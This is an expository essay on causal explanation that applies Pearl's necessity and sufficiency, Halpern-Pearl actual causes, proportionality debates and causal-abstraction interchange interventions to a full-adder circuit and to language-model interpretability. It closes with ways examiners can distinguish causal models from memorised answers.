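Bieger and Thórisson expect a system to explain their AND gate's output by naming B, the input that has just come on, rather than A, which was on all along. Pearl's quantities can reproduce this preference. Suppose that A is on with probability 0.99 and B with probability 0.1, independently, and that both are on now. Turning off either one would turn off the output, so PN is 1 for both. To find PS for A, we imagine that A and the output are off, and then turn A on. The output comes on only if B is already on, which has a probability of 0.1. The same steps for B give a PS of 0.99, the probability that A is on.

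| Input | Probability of being on | PN | PS | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

B therefore scores higher than A on sufficiency but not on necessity. The identity gives the same values as the last column: 0.099 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.1 for A, and 0.099 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.99 for B.

The same reasoning explains why we don't blame oxygen for a fire. Oxygen is necessary, but adding it to a room that lacks it would rarely start a fire. A dropped match is much more likely to start one, because oxygen is nearly always there already. Sufficiency alone would also mislead us. If someone shoots at a person from 1,000 metres away and happens to kill them, the shot caused the death, even though most shots from that distance miss. Pearl concludes that an explanation has to balance necessity and sufficiency, but he does not give a formula for doing so.

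The calculation also solves a slightly different puzzle from the one in the 2017 paper. B scores higher in the calculation because it is rarely on, whereas Bieger and Thórisson favour B because it has just come on. If each input were on half the time, PS would be 0.5 for both, but B would still be the right answer if A had been on all morning when B came on. To get that result, we have to treat A as fixed, much as Mackie did with his causal field. Among cases where A is on, turning on B always produces the output.

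Another difficulty is that PS describes a type of event, while an explanation usually concerns a particular one. Pearl imagines a marksman who hits his target 99% of the time and a prisoner who might die of fright. The prisoner dies, and the bullet is found in his leg. PS for the shot is still 0.99, although this shot did not kill him. Pearl fixes this by adding the evidence e as something the shot would have produced: P(yₓ | eₓ, x′, y′). This is the probability that a shot that lands in the leg would kill a living prisoner, which is 0 if only a chest wound is fatal.

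### When neither input was necessary

When both inputs to an OR gate are on, each is sufficient to keep the output on, but neither is necessary, because the output stays on if only one of them is turned off. Pearl's version is a firing squad in which two perfect marksmen shoot on the same order. Each shot has a probability of necessity (PN) of 0 and a probability of sufficiency (PS) of 1, so if a cause has to be necessary, neither shot caused the death.

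Counting every sufficient condition as a cause does not fix this. Pearl describes a lamp with two switches, either of which can turn it on. Switch 1 also disconnects switch 2, so if both are on, switch 1 is lighting the lamp and switch 2 is doing nothing. We have to look at the wiring to see this, because PN and PS depend only on how the lamp responds to each switch, and it responds to both in the same way.

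Halpern and Pearl's definition of an *actual cause* uses the wiring. In outline, x is an actual cause of y in a particular case if it meets three conditions:

1. Both x and y happened.
2. We can set some of the other variables in the model so that y depends on x. Under those settings, y disappears if we change x. If we leave x alone, y must survive, even when we apply only some of the settings or return other variables to their actual values.
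3. No part of x would do on its own.

In their example, two arsonists each drop a match in a dry forest, where one match would have been enough to start the fire. To test the first match, we suppose that the second arsonist did not drop his. The fire then depends on the first match, so that match is a cause. The same test shows that the second match is also a cause. Under this definition, A and B are each a cause in the OR gate.

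Halpern later changed the second condition, and *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) uses the newer version, which lets us hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. This works well when one cause acts before another can. For example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so her throw was not necessary. But Billy's rock did not hit the intact bottle. If we hold that fact fixed, the bottle would have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the outcome does not depend on it whichever actual facts we hold fixed.

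The result for the OR gate is different under the newer version. When we test A alone, we have to leave B on, as it actually was, so turning off A makes no difference. The same is true of B. Turning off both inputs does turn off the output, so A and B together are the cause, and each is only a part of it.

"No more and no less" therefore has no single answer here. "A is on" and "B is on" each give a minimal sufficient set, but each omits the other input. "A and B are on" gives the whole cause according to Halpern and Pass, but includes more than was needed to turn the output on. Only "at least one input is on" is both necessary and sufficient. Halpern and Pearl do not allow "or" in an explanation, although they suggest adding a variable to the model for whether *any* arsonist dropped a match. An examiner who uses an overdetermined case should therefore accept several answers, or ask a follow-up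 question such as whether the output would have stayed on without A.

### What the listener already knows

In Halpern and Pearl's theory, the cause of an event depends on the facts and the model, but its explanation also depends on what the person asking already knows. Halpern and Pearl borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, in which Mr. Johansson has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. Someone who knows that asbestos causes cancer, but not where he worked, needs to hear about his job, while someone who already knows about his job needs to hear that asbestos causes cancer.

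They represent a listener's knowledge as a set of *contexts*, the possible states of the background that the listener has not ruled out. A statement explains an outcome to that listener if it meets four conditions:

- **EX1.** The outcome occurs in every context that the listener considers possible, so the listener already accepts that it happened.
- **EX2.** In every such context where the statement is true, it gives a cause of the outcome.
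- **EX3.** The statement has no part that could be left out.
- **EX4.** The listener considers it possible that the statement is true, and also possible that it is false. It must be news.

In EX2, a "sufficient cause" may include irrelevant parts, such as the sneeze in "the first arsonist dropped a match and sneezed". EX3 then removes the sneeze. Sufficiency has a different meaning in Pearl's probability of sufficiency (PS).

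Under EX4, an examiner who has the wiring diagram and has set the inputs already knows why the carry is 1, so no answer can explain it to them. Even a listener who knows only that a gate is an AND gate and that its output is on can work out that both inputs are on, so telling them this explains nothing. An examiner can therefore grade an explanation only by imagining a listener who knows less. If that listener knows that A has been on all along, but not what kind of gate it is, then "it's an AND gate and B is on" explains the output, and mentioning A would add nothing.

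Halpern and Pass use revised conditions that bring sufficiency closer to Pearl's sense. Bringing about everything in the explanation must produce the outcome in *every* context the listener considers possible. In any context where the explanation and the outcome both hold, at least one part of the explanation must be part of a cause of the outcome. Halpern and Pass keep the conditions of minimality and news value, but they treat an explanation the listener already knows as trivial instead of ruling it out.

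This version gives the expected answer for the adder. For a listener who knows the equations but not the inputs, all eight combinations of inputs are possible. Setting A and C to 1 makes the carry 1 in all eight. Setting only A to 1 does not, since B and C might both be 0, and adding B's value to A and C would be superfluous. "A and C are both 1" is therefore an explanation. So is "A and B are both 1", unless we also require an explanation to be true. Halpern and Pearl leave that requirement out of their definition but say it is easy to add. Under the older conditions, "A is 1" would be a complete explanation for a listener who already knew that the carry was 1, but Bieger and Thórisson want the explanation to include C as well.

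Explanations can also be partial. Suppose that Victoria has a tan, and we learn that she went to the Canary Islands. If there is a 90% chance that it was sunny there, Halpern and Pearl call the trip a partial explanation with a *goodness* of 0.9. They separately define *explanatory power* as the probability, before we knew the outcome, that the stated factor would bring it about. Oxygen can have high goodness as an explanation of a forest fire, but it has very little explanatory power. More detailed explanations tend to have more power but are less likely to be true, and Halpern and Pearl leave open how to balance the two.

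Halpern and Pearl's theory can count a mere label for unknown causes as an explanation. Suppose a television sometimes loses its picture for unknown reasons. If we treat those reasons as background in the model, the blank screen may have no explanation. If we add a variable that stands for them, that variable becomes an explanation. Halpern and Pearl compare this to introducing gods to explain otherwise inexplicable events, or naming a cluster of symptoms so that the name can explain them. An AI system could meet the theory's formal conditions with such a label, so an examiner needs to ask what else the named variable affects.

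### Wider definitions and faster calculations

Halpern and Pass also give a definition that doesn't depend on causal models: A is a cause of B if there is some true statement C such that, keeping C true, B would not have happened without A. This definition works with any theory of counterfactuals, and it allows causes that refer to someone's beliefs or contain "or". But what counts as a cause depends heavily on which statements can serve as C. If we allow every true statement, including ones built to guarantee the answer, anything counts as a cause of anything that happened alongside it.

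Halpern and Pass describe Bob, who is in a room with a bomb that he could defuse by entering a 100-digit code. He runs away, and the bomb explodes. Halpern and Pearl's definition counts his running away as a cause, because he could have entered the right code. This seems unfair if he did not know the code. By restricting what C can be, Halpern and Pass can make the verdict depend on what Bob would have typed. But if the code had only one digit, and he could have tried every possibility, it seems right to count his running away as a cause. They suggest that setting aside abnormal possibilities, such as guessing 100 digits correctly, may solve the problem, and are still working on how to do so.

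Searching for actual causes can take too much computation to be practical. There may be exponentially many sets of variables to hold fixed, so exact methods work only on small models. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called probabilistic causal impact (PCI), which randomly samples many of these sets, checks for necessity and sufficiency with each one held fixed, and averages the results into a score, instead of searching for a single set that reveals a dependence.

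Their main example is a bank that checks the credit of men and rejects all women. Alice, who has bad credit, applies and is rejected. If she had been a man, the bank would have checked her credit and still rejected her. If her credit had been good, the bank would have rejected her without checking it. Neither change alone would have got her the loan, so neither her gender nor her credit was necessary. But Alice did not fail a credit check. If we hold that fixed and change her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender was the cause. PCI ranks gender above credit, but it gets the order wrong if it doesn't hold variables fixed.

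On a test model that included overdetermination and pre-emption (one cause acting before another can), PCI agreed with the theory of actual causes on all ten checks. Urbaniak and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a factor's score is positive exactly when it is an actual cause. But the method needs a causal model to start with, and the analyst has to choose the probability of sampling each set of variables. If only a rare set reveals the dependence, sampling can miss the dependence, and finding it may take as long as an exhaustive search.

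### Which cause people name

Psychologists have studied how people choose among several causes of the same event. In 2008, Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser gave 18 philosophy students a story about a receptionist's pens. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens and professors are not, but both usually do. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen, and later the receptionist needs to take a message but has no pens left. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students tended to agree that the professor had caused the problem (averaging 2.2) and to disagree that the assistant had (−1.2).

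Pearl's probabilities do not predict this result. Both groups usually take pens, so neither event was rarer than the other. The professor's action was abnormal only in that it broke a rule. The students may have been judging who was to blame, but Christopher Hitchcock and Knobe found a similar pattern in 2009 with wires, which it makes little sense to blame. In their example, a machine short-circuits if two wires touch the battery at the same time. One wire is supposed to touch it and the other is not, and people named the misplaced wire as the cause.

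The misplaced wire resembles input B of the AND gate, but the preference for abnormal causes depends on how the causes combine. Thomas Icard, Jonathan Kominsky and Knobe proposed in 2017 that people imagine alternatives to what happened, and more often imagine normal ones. When they imagine a cause being absent, they consider whether it was necessary, and when they imagine it being present, they consider whether it was sufficient. This gives a score for each cause:

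strength = P(absent) × necessity + P(present) × sufficiency

Here necessity means that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause if everything else had stayed the same, and sufficiency is the probability that the cause would produce the outcome if the other causes varied as they normally do. For the AND gate with the probabilities above, A scores 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.109, and B scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.999. This is one way to set the balance that Pearl left open. For an OR gate with both inputs on, necessity is 0 and sufficiency is 1, so each input's score is its probability of being on, which is 0.99 for the normal input A and 0.1 for B. Icard and colleagues tested this prediction with stories, including one about a motion detector that goes off if anyone is in the room. As predicted, people rated the abnormal event as less of a cause when either event would have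 been enough.

The wording of the question also affects the explanation people give. In 1989, Ann McGill asked students to explain why they or their best friends had chosen a university subject. They tended to mention features of the person when asked why *this person* in particular had chosen it, and features of the subject when asked why the person had chosen *this subject* in particular. The choice was the same, but the first question implied a contrast with other people and the second with other subjects.

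Listeners can use these habits to learn more than a speaker states. Lara Kirfel, Icard and Tobias Gerstenberg showed in 2022 that people who hear an explanation can infer whether the named cause was normal if they know how the two causes combine, and can infer how the causes combine if they know whether the named cause was normal. A speaker who says "because B came on" may therefore also convey that A was nothing new.

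A good explanation is thus partly a matter of audience, but only partly. No listener's interests can turn the falling barometer into a cause of the rain, or Billy's late rock into a cause of the broken bottle. The audience affects which of the real causes are worth naming. For a system under examination, this means that a question about "the" cause is fair only if it supplies the contrast and says what the listener knows. (Researchers have since put questions about necessary and sufficient causes to language models.)

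An examiner can also vary the contrast in the question to see whether the system's answer changes accordingly. The system should answer B when asked why the AND gate's output is on now when it was off a minute ago, and A when asked why this gate is on when the one beside it, whose input B is also on, is still off.

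## At what level of detail should causes be named?

We can describe the same cause more or less finely, so one question can have several correct answers. Suppose the adder's inputs are A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0, and an examiner asks why the carry, Y, is 1. These answers are all true:

- At least two inputs are on.
- The first AND gate fired. (This is the gate that receives A and B.)
- Certain transistors switched on and connected the carry wire to the power supply.

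Bieger and Thórisson hold that the right level of detail depends on the question being asked. Philosophers have tried to say which level is right when the question isn't enough to determine it.

### What each answer is good for

"At least two inputs are on" is the best answer to when an adder carries. It holds for every working adder, whatever its parts. We can also infer from it that the carry would have stayed on if we had turned B off and C on. But it doesn't help someone who has to repair the chip.

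"The first AND gate fired" best explains how this circuit produced the carry. If that gate broke and always gave 0, the carry would be wrong whenever A and B were both on. It would still be right when C was on with only one of A and B, because that carry comes from the other AND gate. An engineer who knows this can find the fault by trying different inputs.

The transistor answer starts with the AND gate, which many chips build from six transistors. When A and B are both at a high voltage, two transistors in series conduct and connect an internal wire to ground. The low voltage on that wire switches on another transistor, which connects the gate's output to the power supply. The OR gate then passes the signal on in a similar way. This is the best answer if someone wants to know why the carry arrived late, or whether it would still arrive if the supply voltage dropped.

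### Yablo's pigeon

In 1992, the philosopher Stephen Yablo imagined a pigeon, Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. As *Proportionality* (2021) recounts, Yablo held that the target's red colour, not its scarlet colour, caused her to peck. "Scarlet" is too specific, because she would have pecked at any shade of red. Yablo called a cause *proportional* to its effect if it is neither too specific nor too general.

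*Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, a survey of the debate, describes his test, in which one cause "screens off" another if the effect would still have happened had the first occurred without the second. Red screens off scarlet, since Sophie would have pecked at a red target that wasn't scarlet. A proportional cause screens off all the more specific versions of itself and isn't screened off by any more general version.

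In the adder, the proportional cause of the carry being on is "at least two inputs are on". This screens off the more specific "A and B are both on", because the carry would still have been on if a different two inputs had been on. "At least one input is on" is too general, because the carry would have been off if only one had been on.

This result depends on which alternatives we consider. In the rightmost column of a sum, nothing can be carried in, so C is always 0. A and B are then both on exactly when at least two inputs are on, so both descriptions fit the carry equally well.

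Proportionality also counts against the transistor answer. The survey cites the philosopher Hilary Putnam's example of a square peg that does not fit into a round hole. The shapes explain this better than the exact physical state of the peg and the hole, because the peg still would not fit if the particles were arranged differently but the shapes were the same. Similarly, the carry would still have been on if the adder had used mechanical switches instead of transistors.

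Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with "scarlet". Some think it is false that the scarlet colour caused the peck, some think it is true but explains less, and some think it is merely odd to say. Which view is right affects whether an examiner should fail such an answer or only take off a mark. "A and B are both on" should only lose a mark, because turning off either input would have turned off the carry.

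### What if things had been different?

The philosopher James Woodward values causal explanations because they answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and the best explanations answer the most questions of this kind. By that standard, a full account of the transistors is better than the other two answers because it covers changes in voltage as well as every change of input and every broken gate. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, points out that for this reason the more detailed explanation is always better on Woodward's original account.

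Woodward later added his own version of proportionality. An explanation should accurately specify the conditions under which the effect would have been different, and nothing else. A description of the cause is too fine if it distinguishes between states that have the same effect. A list of exact voltages is too fine because a vast number of such lists correspond to Y = 1.

But proportionality can only be used to compare finer and coarser descriptions of the same thing, such as scarlet and red. Franklin-Hall distinguishes describing something more finely from showing the steps inside a mechanism. "The first AND gate fired" describes a step between the inputs and the carry, rather than a more specific way for at least two inputs to be on. Proportionality is therefore a reason to prefer "at least two inputs are on" to "A and B are both on", but it doesn't determine whether to mention the gate.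 An examiner can settle that by asking *how* the inputs turned on the carry.

In more recent work, Woodward no longer rules out extra detail, holding that proportionality allows coarse variables but doesn't require them. He adds that explanations in terms of fundamental physics are never available in practice, so the best ones we can give are always at a higher level. This argument is less useful for computers, because we can get a complete wiring diagram of a chip or a complete list of a network's weights and still want a shorter explanation.

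### Removing what makes no difference

Michael Strevens looks for the most general description of a cause that is still enough to produce the effect. He starts with the full causal story and removes whatever makes no difference. For the adder, we can start with the exact state of the chip and replace each voltage with "high" or "low", and it still follows that the carry is on. We can also leave out C and both XOR gates, because the first AND gate is enough to turn on the OR gate, but we can't leave out A or B. The result is close to the gate answer: A and B were on, so the first AND gate fired and turned on the OR gate.

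"At least two inputs are on" is more general still and also enough for the carry. But Strevens wants the processes an explanation covers to be *cohesive*, meaning similar to one another. A and B produce the carry through the first AND gate, while C with either A or B produces it through an XOR gate and the other AND gate. Strevens suggests that fundamental physics determines which processes are similar. If so, these routes may be too different to group together, and the explanation should stay at the level of the gates.

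Others think similarity should be judged in the terms of the science that gives the explanation. The philosopher Brian Weatherson argues that explanations in fields like psychology and economics can be good even when the underlying physical processes vary widely. In arithmetic, the three pairs of inputs are alike because each adds up to two, so we can go on to the most general answer. Strevens's method thus gives different results for the adder depending on whether we treat it as electronics or as a calculator.

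### Rigging the variables

Franklin-Hall's main objection is that we can make almost any explanation look proportional by choosing its variables carefully. In Woodward's theory, a variable can be anything with at least two possible values. Suppose our variable for the target's colour has only two, scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet but not at cyan, so the values of the cause match those of the effect perfectly. The scarlet explanation now does as well as the red one. The same trick works for the adder if we contrast "A and B are on and C is off" with "all three are off".

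We could try to prevent this by requiring the variable to cover every way the effect might come about. "Red or not red" is then better than "scarlet or cyan", because it also covers crimson and green. But Sophie might also peck if someone fed her, tickled her chin or electrically stimulated her cerebellum. The best explanation would then be that she saw a red target *or* got food *or* was tickled *or* received a shock to the brain. For the adder, it would be that at least two inputs were on, or the OR gate had jammed, or someone had connected the carry wire to a battery. This is hardly more informative than "something turned the carry on". Franklin-Hall complains that such explanations are so high-level that they cause "a kind of explanatory hypoxia".

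Woodward replies that scientists have good reasons for keeping some variables separate, and that we should not combine causes if we can change each one independently and they work through different pathways. Sophie's food and the colour of her target therefore need separate variables. But we can also change A, B and C independently, and different pairs of them work through different gates. On a strict reading, Woodward's rule would also forbid combining them into "at least two inputs are on". The survey notes that his proposal needs precise criteria for what counts as a single intervention or pathway.

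Yablo suggests balancing proportionality against *naturalness*, the degree to which a property marks a real division in the world. Red is more natural than "red or food or tickling". Critics find this notion mysterious, and it can give odd results. Suppose a pigeon pecks at both red and yellow targets, and physicists discover that all red and yellow things reflect a special kind of photon, which the pigeon can't tell from other kinds. "Red or yellow" would turn out to be a more natural property than we thought, but it would explain the peck no better than before.

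Cohesion also rules out the long list, because feeding a pigeon and showing it a red target work in very different ways. But Carolina Sartorio argues that some causes do have the form "this or that", so banning all such causes would go too far.

None of these replies gives a general rule for choosing variables. An examiner needs such a rule less, because they can specify the variables in the question, for example by asking for an answer in terms of A, B and C. The examiner can also ask about alternatives that a rigged variable leaves out. If a system contrasts the actual inputs only with "all three are off", the examiner can ask what would have happened with A and C on.

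### When a high-level description is true

An explanation may be at a convenient level but false of the system. Someone could draw a neat diagram of gates for a chip that works in a completely different way. The theory of *causal abstraction* says when a high-level description is true of a low-level system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the basic condition as follows:

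τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is a causal model of the low-level system, and H is the high-level model. Lᵢ is L after an intervention i. Run gives the values that all of a model's variables settle into. The map τ (tau) translates low-level states into high-level ones, and ω (omega) does the same for interventions.

The equation requires two procedures to give the same result for every intervention that has a translation. In the first, we intervene on the low-level system, let it run and translate the outcome. In the second, we translate the intervention and carry it out on the high-level model.

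For the chip, L could describe voltages and H the gates. The map τ translates a high voltage as 1 and a low voltage as 0. With A and B on and C off, we hold the output of the first AND gate at a low voltage. The carry wire's voltage falls, which translates as Y = 0. In the diagram, we set the first AND gate to 0 and calculate Y = 0 OR (0 AND 0) = 0, which matches. If the chip had a hidden second connection from A and B to the carry, the carry wire's voltage would have stayed high. The diagram would then be wrong about how the chip works, even though it predicted the right carry for every input.

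*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this kind of agreement does not show where the low-level system represents each high-level variable. A stricter version, called *constructive abstraction*, assigns each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables and ignores any that are left over. For the arithmetic description of the adder, we can group A, B and C into one variable, N, the number of inputs that are on. Y is 1 if N is at least 2. Turning on only A and B translates to do(N = 2), as does turning on only A and C, and the carry comes on in both cases.

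"At least one input is on" can't replace N. Turning on A alone makes it true, and so does turning on both A and B, but only the second produces a carry. So no rule could predict the carry from this variable. Causal abstraction rules out descriptions that are too coarse in this way, but not ones that are too fine. All three accounts of the adder can be true of the same chip, so the choice between them still depends on the question being asked.

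### Swapping a partial sum

The parts of a neural network aren't labelled with what they do, so researchers have to guess a high-level model and test it. The Stanford AI Lab illustrates this with a small network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers to get a partial sum, S₁, stores the third number separately, and then adds it to S₁.

If the inputs are 1, 3 and 5, then S₁ is 4 and the total is 9. If they are 4, 5 and 6, S₁ is 9 and the total is 15. If we rerun 1, 3 and 5 but replace the partial sum of 4 with the 9 from the other run, the output should be 9 + 5 = 14 according to the hypothesis.

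To test the network itself, we first guess which of its three hidden neurons stores S₁. We run the network on 4, 5 and 6 and record that neuron's value. Then we run it on 1, 3 and 5, replacing the neuron's value with the recorded one. This is called an *interchange intervention*. An output of 14 is evidence that the neuron holds the partial sum. If it held only the third number, we would expect 1 + 3 + 6 = 10. If it held the total, we would expect 15, and if it did nothing, the output would still be 9.

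One successful swap could be a coincidence. The hypothesis is true of the network only if the swaps give the right results for all inputs. In practice, researchers test many swaps and report the *interchange intervention accuracy*, the percentage that give the output the high-level model predicts. A network can get every ordinary sum right and still do badly on this measure, because it may compute its answers differently from the high-level model. Researchers can also train the network on the swaps, but this gives it the structure they want instead of revealing what it had already learned.

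A network may also spread a variable over several neurons. For example, one neuron could hold the partial sum plus the third number, and another the partial sum minus the third number. Adding their values and halving the result gives the partial sum. To swap it, we translate the neurons' values into the partial sum and the third number, change the partial sum, and translate back. Researchers call such a translation an *alignment map*. A method called distributed alignment search trains the map to make as many swaps as possible succeed. The map is normally limited to rotations, which turn the axes along which we measure the neurons' activity without bending or stretching anything.

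Geiger and colleagues describe a case in which this was necessary. A network sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. A natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. In an earlier study, researchers failed to match this algorithm to separate groups of neurons in a trained network, but succeeded after a rotation.

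### Can any network match any algorithm?

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow any reversible map, however complicated, we can match any network to any algorithm under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
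2. No layer of the network loses information about the input.
3. Every possible output can be produced by some state of each layer.
4. The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, to fit the steps of the algorithm.
5. The network gives the right answers.

The second and third assumptions suggest why this is possible. If a layer still contains everything about the input, a map can recover the input from it and calculate whatever variable the algorithm needs. After a swap, the map can set the layer to a state that leads to the output the algorithm predicts, so the map carries out the algorithm and the network only turns that state into the output.

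Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps on real networks. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses the order of the names to choose between them. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. With a flexible map, the swaps were 100% accurate even in models with random weights, which could not do the task. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes a network that gives the right answers.

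With the usual restricted maps, swap accuracy in the largest model rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. This makes the restricted maps look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify that intuition. They recommend restricting the map if there is reason to think the network stores the relevant information in a simple, linear way. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed way to do that.

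Swaps made with the flexible maps had low accuracy when the names in the test sentences differed from those used in training. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples.

Geiger and colleagues build their reply on this point. They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements every algorithm that some map can match to it. They think it would be hard to ask for more than this if we wanted to explain only one fixed set of inputs and outputs. But we usually want to know how a system will behave in cases we haven't seen, and a map made to fit the known cases may be useless for predicting this. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and can compare the results. If we say the child does this by following a general algorithm for comparing pairs, we should expect the child to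 succeed with pairs of arrows too. If the child fails, the explanation was wrong or too broad.

They cite evidence that variables found with linear maps can help predict how a language model will handle new versions of a task, such as one that gives a price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. They also say that nobody has found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers have found small networks that do. This supports starting with linear maps but doesn't prove that they are always right.

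### A carry that the model did not use

Even linear maps can be misleading. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for the carry inside Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that gets more than 99% of two-digit additions right. There is a carry in 27 + 64 = 91, because the units add up to 11, but none in 18 + 11 = 29. If the model stores the carry as a separate variable, replacing its value in the first sum with the value from the second should change the answer from 91 to 81.

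Earlier researchers had failed to find this variable with rotations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues used a slightly more flexible map, which could also stretch and skew two of the dimensions, and many of the swaps now worked. When they then removed those two dimensions from the model's activity, its accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so it could evidently add without them.

The map had apparently joined two unrelated directions in the model's activity, one that separated sums with a carry from sums without one and another that raised or lowered the answer. Linking them made the presence of a carry control the tens digit. The researchers could also use the carry direction to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which no correct method of addition would do. They call such combinations *parasite features*. The removal test is strong but not conclusive evidence, because networks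 can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

They also tested a smaller model, Pythia-1b, on a deliberately absurd rule: a sentence with a male subject takes a singular verb, and one with a female subject takes a plural verb, as in "the woman next to the counter *are*". No competent model of English follows this rule, but the map still made the subject's gender control the verb. They conclude that passing the swap test is necessary but not sufficient for a high-level variable to be a true description of the network.

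Researchers can make these tests more informative by reporting when the swaps fail. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) proposes grouping inputs that can be swapped successfully with each other, instead of reporting only an average. For example, a network might use a partial sum for small numbers but not for large ones, and an average would hide the difference. *Position* (2026) calls on researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims, including the assumption that the match between the network and the high-level model holds under intervention.

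## How can causal questions tell a causal model from memorised answers?

A system can produce a correct explanation from a causal model or from memory, and an examiner has to find out which it used. Many "what if" questions can't settle this, because a short table is enough to answer them. The full adder shows which questions a table can't answer.

### A table and a model of the gates

Imagine two systems that have to answer questions about the adder. One of them, TABLE, stores only the adder's results:

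| A | B | C | X (sum) | Y (carry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The other, GATES, calculates H, X and Y from a model of the five gates and their connections, and stores no results.

When A = 1, B = 0 and C = 1, both systems output Y = 1. If the examiner asks what Y would have been if C had been 0, TABLE reads the row for 1, 0, 0 and correctly answers 0. It can also look up what would have happened if A had been 0 or B had been 1. By comparing these rows, TABLE can work out that A and C mattered and B did not, and give the explanation "A and C are both 1". Mathematically, the table is a causal model, because its eight rows give the outcome of every possible intervention on the inputs.

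TABLE fails when the examiner asks about changes inside the circuit. Suppose the inputs stay at 1, 0 and 1, but someone holds the internal wire H at 0. GATES calculates Y = (1 AND 0) OR (0 AND 1) = 0, so the carry goes off. TABLE has no column for H, and its rows don't determine the answer, because circuits with different wiring can share the same table. For example, an adder that produces its carry with (A AND B) OR (A AND C) OR (B AND C) has the same eight rows, but holding H at 0 would leave its carry on.

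The examiner can also change the mechanism. If we replace the OR gate with an AND gate, the carry never comes on, because the AND gate needs both half-adders to carry at once. The half-adder for A and B carries only when both are 1, which makes H equal 0 and stops the other half-adder from carrying. If we replace the OR gate with an XOR gate, nothing changes, because the two gates differ only when both their inputs are 1, which never happens here. Asking both questions helps because a system that assumes every change will break the circuit would get only the first one right.

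### A machine with every answer stored

Someone could extend TABLE to cover these questions. A gate with two inputs can behave in 16 ways, so there are 16⁵ = 1,048,576 ways to choose the adder's five gates. With eight combinations of inputs for each, the table would need about 8.4 million rows, which a phone could store. Correct answers about replaced gates therefore don't prove that a system has a causal model.

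The philosopher Ned Block described an extreme case of this in 1981. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation short enough to type in an hour. When a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins that way and prints the next line. Block thought this machine would have no more intelligence than a toaster, even though it would talk as well as a person.

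Nobody could build Block's machine. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰⁰ strings of 100 words. Even if only ten words made sense at each point, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ strings, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's argument only requires the machine to be logically possible, because it is about what intelligence means. But an examiner only has to deal with machines that exist. If there are far more possible questions than any machine could store answers to, and the examiner picks some at random after the system has been built, consistently correct answers are strong evidence that the system isn't using a complete table.

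A language model can rely on memory even without a complete table. It may have learned patterns that give the right answer to most questions of a familiar kind. It has probably also read about the adder's gates as well as its inputs and outputs, so it may answer questions about the gates from memory too. Researchers have tried to prevent this by asking models to suppose something false or by altering familiar problems.

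### What if 10 were divisible by 3?

In *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, González and Nori (2024) tested language models using two of Pearl's measures. The probability of necessity (PN) is the probability that the effect would have disappeared without the cause, and the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the probability that adding the cause would have produced the effect. The paper's simplest problem uses the rule that a number divisible by both 2 and 3 is also divisible by 6, with divisibility by 3 as the cause and divisibility by 6 as the effect.

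They could calculate the true values for the numbers from 1 to 400. Of these, 66 are divisible by 6, and none would be if it were not divisible by 3, so PN is 1. Another 267 are not divisible by 3. If they were, only the 134 even ones would be divisible by 6, so PS is 134/267, or about 0.50.

González and Nori then had the models supply the answers. The direct question was whether a number was divisible by 6, and the counterfactual question was whether it would be, assuming it was divisible by 3. They asked a model each question ten times and calculated PN and PS from its replies. GPT-4 came very close to the true values, with a PN of 0.984 and a PS of 0.505. GPT-3.5 was nearly perfect on the direct questions but got more than 25% of the counterfactual ones wrong.

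Two other problems were harder. In one, the models had to judge how making a number odd or even affects whether the sum of three numbers is even. In the other, Rafa, Lara and Emma share 20 candies at a birthday party. The party is happy if everyone gets the same number, or if Rafa gets the most and his guests get equal shares of at least one each. The models had to judge how much it mattered that Lara and Emma got equal shares. None of the three models tested (GPT-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) matched the true probabilities of necessity and sufficiency (PN and PS) on either problem. Some of the estimated probabilities were negative because a model's direct and counterfactual answers contradicted each other.

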